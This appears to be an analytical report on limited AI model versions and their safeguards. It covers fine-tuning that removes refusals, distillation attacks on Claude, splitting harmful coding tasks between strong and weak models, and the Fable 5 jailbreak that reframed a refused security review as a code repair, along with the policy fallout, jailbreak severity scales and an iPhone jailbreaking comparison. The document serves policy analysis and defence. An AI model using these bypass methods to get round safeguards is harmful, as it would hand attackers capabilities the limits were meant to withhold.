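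Published copies also spare most users the cost of unlocking a model themselves. In the earlier example of a company selling two versions, each customer had to unlock their own copy, and the limited version was profitable if doing so cost enough. With an open-weight model, one person can unlock it and publish the result for everybody else to download. A company would therefore struggle to give away a locked copy and charge for the unlocked one. Some businesses would still pay because they want support or don't trust altered files, but a limit meant to prevent serious harm can't depend on people avoiding those files.

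A provider of hosted fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training examples, refuse the job, test the new model before anyone uses it, and withdraw it later if it turns out to be bad. The provider's classifiers can also keep checking requests and answers. The provider has to test the model as well as inspect the examples, because even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals.

Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from both open-weight models and models that companies let customers fine-tune through hosted services. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that until there are safeguards that survive fine-tuning, releasing any model that users can fine-tune also means releasing its "evil twin", a model that is as capable as the original and will help with any harmful purpose within its abilities.

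This assumption is sensible for open weights but too pessimistic for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider can shut the twin down. The shutdown may still come too late if the user needed only one answer. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and providers may have improved their checks since then.

A model whose safeguards have been removed by fine-tuning can do only as much harm as the original model's capabilities allow. Murphy and colleagues therefore want companies to show, before letting anyone fine-tune a model, that it couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. OpenAI tried to show this by testing gpt-oss. A company whose model would fail such a test could still sell access to it, but would have to keep the weights private and not let ordinary customers fine-tune the model.

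## Can users get the ability without unlocking the model?

Users can often get something close to the locked ability without unlocking the model. A rival company can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, an attacker can divide a task between a limited model and an unrestricted one, and anyone can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In cybersecurity, that wait is currently about six or seven months.

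### What a limit protects

Suppose a criminal group would succeed in 60% of its attacks with the full version of a model, 20% with the limited version and 45% with the best open-weight model. The limit seems to cut the group's success rate by 40 percentage points. But the group won't settle for the limited version when it can download something better, so the limit really cuts it by only 15:

protection from a limit = success with the full version − success with the best substitute

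If a new open-weight model raises the 45% to 58%, the limit protects against almost nothing but still interrupts as many harmless customers. The gap also differs between tasks, and it was close to zero for those in the June 2026 report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, because weaker models could do them too.

Substitutes also limit how much a company can profit from restricting its product. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. A company that held back much more than those three points of performance from paying customers would probably lose some of them.

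### Copying the model's answers

Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily produce.

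Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three companies had publicly responded when it was published. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Anthropic has detailed records of its own traffic, so its account of the copying is fairly credible. Its claim that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to check. Anthropic also has an interest in making that claim, because it competes with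 the companies and supports export controls on the chips they need.

A copy of a model may lack the original's safeguards. Whoever makes the copy chooses what to train it on, and can collect useful answers and leave out refusals. The copy also doesn't come with Anthropic's classifiers or account checks.

A limited version restricts what a copier can collect. Someone who asks Fable 5 to write a cyberattack gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so the copy can't learn Fable's method. Lee and colleagues' new model likewise learned no Korean from outputs that contained none. But the February campaigns mostly targeted programming, reasoning and software tool use, and much of Opus 5's hacking ability seems to have come from general skills like these. A company could therefore copy only harmless answers and still end up with a model better at cyberattacks.

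### Making copying harder

If people trying to copy Fable 5 by training another model on its answers trigger its distillation classifier, they still get answers to train on, but from Opus 4.8. Anthropic also looks for coordinated activity across accounts, shares signs of copying with other AI companies, and has tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up accounts that copiers most often exploited.

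With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to protect the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which is especially valuable for training. Customers' software receives this reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message. *Preserved thinking* explains that copiers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to make Claude reveal the reasoning. The service now returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed. At first this check applied only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most concentrated abuse, but with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all API accounts. On the 5.2 models, the encrypted reasoning also works only for the account that created it or accounts linked to it, so a copier can't easily resume from a new account after a ban.

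As a result, some honest developers have to rewrite their software, because programs often shorten or edit long conversations to save money. They can instead have the service discard the affected reasoning, but this can make Claude produce many more tokens, which the developer pays for.

These measures should make copying slower and more expensive, though Anthropic hasn't said by how much. They don't affect answers that copiers have already collected.

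### Dividing a task between two models

An attacker may be able to complete a harmful task without getting a dangerous answer from the strong model. Many harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that is plainly malicious. The attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model that refuses bad requests, and the easy part to a weak model that doesn't refuse them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested how well this works.

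In their main experiment, the researchers tried to get models to write programs that did a useful job but contained a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems at about the level of an advanced class, each with three possible flaws, for a total of 300 tasks. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3, and the weak ones were five open-weight models. The researchers also had each model do both parts by itself, to check that any improvement came from combining models rather than just from splitting up the work.

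The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by four of the weak models. Claude 3 Opus completed none by itself, because it refused.

| Weak model | Alone, in one step | Alone, in two steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 13B** | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

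Llama 2 70B gained the most because it could rarely write a good program from scratch, but it could edit the code and didn't refuse to add the flaw. Llama 2 13B gained little, so adding a strong model doesn't help much if the weak model can't do its own part of the task.

Some tasks have no obvious harmless part. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model generate related but harmless problems, which the strong model solved. The weak model then used the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

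The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the programs, and another AI model wrote the tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real attacks. They also barely tried to jailbreak the strong models, and jailbreaking might have worked better on some tasks. Still, a few marking errors can't explain the jump from about 3% to 43%. Success generally rose when either model was more capable, and both kinds of model have improved a lot since 2024.

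There is little newer evidence. Trajectory Labs produced complete attacks by pairing Fable 5.1 with a weaker model, but they depended on the weaker model for the critical steps. Fable may have added so little because its classifiers also block a lot of security work that isn't openly malicious, whereas Claude 3 had to recognise a request as bad to refuse it.

A wide safety margin is some defence against attackers who combine the limited model with other tools. Reviewing stored traffic helps less, because the company sees only the harmless part of the work, and the attacker may do the rest on their own computer.

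If the criminal group combines the limited version with the open-weight model and its success rate rises from 45% to 50%, the limit holds the rate down by only 10 points instead of 15. The company can lose this protection without changing its product, since a new open-weight model may work better with it. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing a model in combination with new ones for as long as they offer it.

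### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a dated list of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest general estimate, dated 3 December. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's newer *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only cybersecurity.

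| Estimate | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, October 2025** | General | About 3 months |
| **Epoch AI, May 2026** | General | 4 months on average |
| **AISI, July 2026** | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| **Barry, October 2026** | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| **Raschka, December 2026** | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that used tests that were less public and put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

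AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed since then, but Barry's later figure doesn't suggest that it is still narrowing.

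Users who wait may also pay less. At list prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published the same week as the Axios report, was therefore premature in arguing in June that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from criminals.

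### How long a limit stays useful

The lag gives a rough estimate of how long a limit stays useful. Anthropic expected most users to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so Fable 5's cybersecurity limit mostly held back abilities that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. With a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models would match those abilities between early October and early November. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so its limit would stay useful for four to five months.

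The gap between closed and open-weight models could well last longer. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that open-weight developers may not match them as quickly as they matched earlier models. Some attackers will also be behind the best open-weight model because they can't run a large model or don't know how to use one well.

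Each new Fable model begins a new period of protection, but only for abilities its predecessor lacked. If substitutes keep appearing about six months later, a company that keeps releasing better models will always have about six months of progress worth protecting. It should drop the limits on older abilities as substitutes appear. Anthropic originally aimed to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, which follows this logic, although its classifiers couldn't make that distinction precisely.

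These dates apply only to cybersecurity. AISI says its results can't be used to judge other abilities, and a group planning a biological weapon may be willing to wait half a year.

### Are defenders using the time?

A temporary gap is still valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers catch up. Firefox is the best example so far. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase partly to Mozilla's improved methods for directing the models and filtering their findings, so software makers without a team like Mozilla's may gain much less from the same access.

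When Mozilla publishes a Firefox repair before shipping it to users, attackers can use the repair to build an attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that was months behind the best, had turned such repairs into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

Open-weight developers can give defenders a little more time. Before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai spent two weeks testing the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Access to the strongest closed models is also spreading. Since September, all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1.

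Better evidence would come from testing the software that people use. When an open-weight model catches up with Mythos Preview, researchers could run it on a program as it stood in April 2026 and on the version most users have installed by then. If the model can exploit 100 flaws in the old version and only 20 of them in the new one, defenders have used the time well, but if it can still exploit 90, they have mostly wasted it. The researchers should also test similar programs whose makers had no early access, because some of the flaws would have disappeared without it.

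## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was reported jailbroken?

Researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards normally block. Three days after the model went on sale, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic found in tests that weaker public models could do the same work. About 100 security professionals asked the government to reverse its decision. Fable became available again on 1 July with a stricter classifier. People still disagree about whether the Amazon researchers had unlocked anything.

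### An early claim

Shortly after Fable 5's release on 9 June, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. Pliny had gotten the model to answer after it first refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but the classifiers were still running. Anthropic also found that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable 5, perhaps because the fallback model had answered. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public. In the company's view, a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

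### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken Fable, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

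On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. US law treats giving such technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, but the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone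 else.

### What the researchers obtained

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, gives the fullest account of it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

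Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that, in one case, Fable also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. The company hadn't mentioned this on the day of the shutdown, when its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as finding "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

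Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work".

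The second part of that conclusion is too generous. Anthropic's own list of cybersecurity uses puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, and Anthropic meant Fable to refuse requests in that category from everyone. The demonstration may have been too simple to matter, but the safeguards were still supposed to stop that kind of output.

Anthropic was also judging its own product. Because weaker models could find the flaws it tested, the results couldn't show how well Fable might have done on harder ones with the technique. To find that out, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos can find and public models can't.

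Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the technique wouldn't get that far. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said Fable could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is exploitable, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could go on to build a complete attack, which links several flaws, without human help. He also said a user couldn't give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security flaws. He added that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

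His opinion is worth considering because he knows the field, but he probably hadn't seen the evidence. Moussouris wrote on 15 June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Amazon could have corrected her account, but a spokesperson said the company doesn't share details of its security discussions with governments.

### What worried the government

Officials made a much more serious claim, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If they were right, anyone who learned the workaround could turn the limited version into the full one, and the vetting for Project Glasswing would have been pointless. Foreign governments could presumably find the workaround too.

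The administration didn't publish evidence for this claim. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details, and by 12 June officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. Still, Anthropic ran its tests in response to the Amazon report, so they can't rule out that one of the other companies had found something worse.

Officials were also angry about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and hadn't been told what was wrong. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thinks a jailbreak is trivial may sound dismissive to officials who think it is an emergency.

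Anthropic objected to the standard as well as the decision. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. But CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April, and the institute had found that model about as good as Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. OpenAI may have blocked the jailbreak afterwards, but the government's reasons for treating Fable as a unique danger were still hard to follow.

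Politics may have played a part. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic had made matters worse by choosing her as a reviewer. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some AI models may need export restrictions, questioned the government's motives in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He wanted Congress to set clear rules for testing and approving such models.

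### The open letter

Stamos organised a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June and about 100 a day later, including those of security staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. SC Media quotes the signatories' warning that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". They argued that the ban took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept using whatever they had.

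The signatories also argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the defence. Stamos himself had said that only the Mythos models could build complete attacks unaided, and Anthropic maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. If the signatories were right about Mythos, Anthropic would have had little reason to limit Fable. Their argument is stronger if it covers only what Amazon obtained, which several other models could certainly match.

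### How Fable came back

At first, officials said Anthropic would have to ensure that nobody could get round Fable's safeguards, according to a WIRED report summarised in Ground News' *Claude Explains Why "Claude Fable 5 Is Currently Unavailable"*. Security experts replied that this was impossible.

The government settled for less, and on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The full version therefore returned before the limited one. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, because Anthropic had vetted Mythos's users and knew very little about most of Fable's. By the next day, several agencies had decided that Fable could safely return, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) had not yet agreed.

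The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day after about 19 days offline. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had committed to giving government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The word "approve" supports the view of one person who told Axios that the order had created a de facto licensing system. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

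Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic said that in a very small fraction of cases Fable may still give some information, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure is impressive for the one known technique it covers, but it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a different approach to the same goal. The safety margin was already wider than for any earlier model, and the new classifier flagged even more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging.

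Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make Fable worse for defenders. Anthropic was able to block the technique, but her second prediction was right. After Fable's return, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A programmer who only wants to repair her own code makes requests much like those of Amazon's researchers, so a classifier that blocks their requests will often block hers too.

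The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong", though the phrase doesn't specify how strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious motive to flatter the company. But a favourable verdict also suited the department, which was about to lift the controls.

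### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, so the same finding could be called "narrow" or a "national security threat". After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

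The scale runs from CJS-0 (no real severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

An assessor finds the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes. Two measure what an attacker gains, and two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

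| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| **Breadth** | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

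Capability gain is about skill at hacking, unlike ease of weaponisation, which is about skill at using language models. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require an expert in prompting to operate. Capability gain is also lower if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker then needs the judgement the model was supposed to provide.

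The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise this level but not lower it. For example, a jailbreak that works only once would score low for breadth, but Anthropic could rate it much higher if it revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

The one exception to the adding is when the capability gain is zero. Scoring then stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Amazon's technique would presumably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. It was simple to use and easy to discover, but it produced nothing an attacker couldn't get from other public models, such as Kimi K2.7.

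### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a free component that many programs use to log their activity. Attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's servers.

The same answer from a jailbroken model can become less useful to an attacker as public tools improve. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and gotten it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of computers, so the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same answer, the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

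This is a sensible way to score an answer, but it can be misleading when used to score a technique. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell might also get it to find a similar flaw that nobody knows about yet. An assessor who looked only at the Log4Shell answer would give the technique zero and miss that danger. Before giving a zero, the assessor should try the technique on harder targets, which Anthropic did not do in its comparison with weaker models.

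The zero rule also gives much power to whoever measures capability gain. Companies benefit from a low score and currently do much of the judging. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe their findings are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit that tests models for many of these developers before release, so he has seen the process more closely than most critics.

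While Fable was still offline, CNAS proposed its own four axes for assessing jailbreaks. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth would have been useful in June, because much of the alarm about Mythos concerned its ability to carry out long attacks unaided, whereas Amazon's researchers had needed several manual steps.

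The industry was still discussing proposals in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws. The system's criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely match three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum may have built on Anthropic's draft or arrived at similar criteria independently. Companies did not yet have to follow the proposed system.

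### What counts as unlocking?

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, describes the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and states without qualification that the restriction "was bypassed within days". By this strict standard, a user unlocks a limited version as soon as any blocked task succeeds. Anthropic and Stamos counted a version as unlocked only if the user got something that only the full version could otherwise provide.

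The strict view is easier to apply because it considers only whether the service blocked the request. A company can't excuse a failure by comparing itself with its rivals. A small failure can also be a warning of a larger one. Fable refused to look for flaws and then did much the same work when the request was described differently, which suggests that its safeguards depended too much on wording.

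But companies that followed the strict view would have a reason to block less. Suppose two companies sell the same model, and 10 of the 100 security tasks it can do are dangerous. One company blocks those 10 and, as a precaution, 30 harmless ones, while the other blocks only the 10. A user then finds a trick that gets past the first company's safeguards on five of the harmless tasks. On the strict view, the user has unlocked the more cautious product, even though the other company's product does the same five tasks for anyone who asks. The first company could avoid the embarrassment by dropping its extra blocks, but that would make its product less safe.

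Anthropic's view avoids this problem and is closer to what matters, which is how much more harm an attacker can do. Its weakness is that the standard changes whenever a rival releases a stronger model. More of the abilities Fable blocks become available elsewhere, so a jailbreak that would have been serious in June may not count at all by December. That is reasonable for any one product, but if every company excuses its own failures by pointing to the others, nobody is responsible for the harmful abilities they have collectively made available.

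The strict view is a good standard for deciding whether to investigate, and Anthropic's is a good standard for deciding whether to withdraw a model. The order of 12 June treated a finding that called for investigation as grounds for a recall. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations and test the same technique on other companies' models. With that process in place, government testers with access to Mythos could have checked whether Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do anything that weaker models couldn't, without relying on Anthropic's or Amazon's word.

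## How far does the comparison with iPhone jailbreaking hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for AI models that people download and run themselves, but poorly for hosted services like Fable 5. An iPhone's owner can refuse updates and look for flaws in private, but a Fable customer can do neither. iPhone jailbreaking declined partly because Apple began to offer much of what people had jailbroken their phones to get. AI companies can similarly offer restricted capabilities to security professionals and biologists, but not to the people the limits are meant to stop.

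### The locked phone of 2007

When the iPhone went on sale in the United States in June 2007, it worked only on AT&T's network and ran only Apple's own software. Customers soon wanted to remove both restrictions. Unlocking an iPhone means making it work with another phone company, and jailbreaking it means changing its software so that it runs programs Apple hasn't approved.

In *iPhone Jailbreaking Under the DMCA*, Cheng (2010) explains that tying customers to one network lets phone companies sell handsets cheaply and earn the money back from service fees. By early 2010, an iPhone without a two-year AT&T contract cost $400 more. AT&T refused to unlock iPhones even after the contract ended, so customers couldn't switch to a cheap local plan when they travelled.

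Profit is a weaker explanation for the software restriction, at least at first, because Apple had no apps to sell in 2007. Its main argument was that modified software could damage the phone or expose it to attack. Apple gained a clear commercial reason when it opened the App Store in July 2008. It kept 30% of the price of every app, according to the digital rights group EFF (2012), and owners of jailbroken phones could buy from a rival store.

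AT&T could charge a fee to customers who broke their contracts, but Apple had no similar remedy against people who jailbroke their phones. Cheng points out that a manufacturer might not even know that a customer had done it. Apple therefore had to rely on technical locks.

### From 74 steps to one web page

Hackers produced the first jailbreak in July 2007, about a month after the iPhone's launch, to add their own wallpapers and ringtones. In August, 17-year-old George Hotz showed off an iPhone he had unlocked from AT&T. According to Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, he had spent 500 hours on it with help from other hackers online, and had to open the phone and solder a wire inside it.

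A few weeks later, a student named David Wang published jailbreaking instructions for Windows users that ran to 74 steps. By October, owners could jailbreak an iPhone just by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. People did this to the display phones in Apple's shops until Apple blocked the site on the shops' Wi-Fi. Once a few skilled people had done the hard work, everyone else could benefit with almost no effort.

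Apple used software updates to fix the flaws, and the hackers looked for new ones. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, called it "a cat and mouse game" and said he wasn't sure which animal Apple was. Apple released more than twenty versions of the iPhone's software in three years, and hackers jailbroke many of them. Cheng cites estimates that owners had jailbroken 10% to 25% of all iPhones, though the higher figure seems to come from an analyst's estimate of phones unlocked from AT&T.

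Jailbroken phones had their own app store, Cydia, which opened in February 2008, five months before Apple's. It had 4.5 million weekly users by 2011. Vice puts its annual revenue at $250,000, while the EFF puts it at $10 million. The lower figure may be what remained after Cydia paid developers and covered other costs.

Apple's store met much of the demand for apps, but each app needed Apple's approval, and Apple rejected those that duplicated the iPhone's existing or planned features. Some developers sold their rejected apps to owners of jailbroken phones.

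### Legal permission

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The iPhone's operating system is a copyrighted work, and in 2009 Apple argued that jailbreaking was illegal. Cheng disliked this use of copyright law but concluded that Apple was right unless the government granted an exemption.

The government granted an exemption for jailbreaking on 26 July 2010, at the EFF's request. Apple could previously have sought a $2,500 fine, but *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) notes that the company never did. The exemption allowed owners to jailbreak their phones but didn't oblige Apple to help them. Apple could still fix the flaws that jailbreaks relied on and refuse warranty service on jailbroken phones.

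Such exemptions last three years, and the government has kept renewing this one, extending it to tablets in 2015. In October, the U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. The renewed exemptions would run until October 2030.

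### A flaw that no update could fix

On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, a program that exploits a flaw in the first code an iPhone runs when it starts. Apple builds this code permanently into the chip, so a software update couldn't fix the flaw. In a public warning for the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks such flaws, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion advised that only replacing the device guaranteed protection. The flaw affected every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the total at hundreds of millions of devices and noted that nobody had published a flaw of this kind since 2010.

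Most owners gained little from checkm8. They had to connect their phone to a computer to jailbreak it, and restarting the phone undid the jailbreak. On the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, a later tool based on checkm8 also required them to turn off their passcode. An expert quoted in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) expected checkm8 to mainly benefit security researchers studying their own phones. Apple used safer chips in newer models, and in 2023 it stopped offering new versions of iOS for the vulnerable iPhones.

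MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that a similar permanent flaw emerged in the next generation of chips in June 2026. SecurityWeek noted that these chips date from 2018 and 2019. An attacker again needs to connect a cable to the phone.

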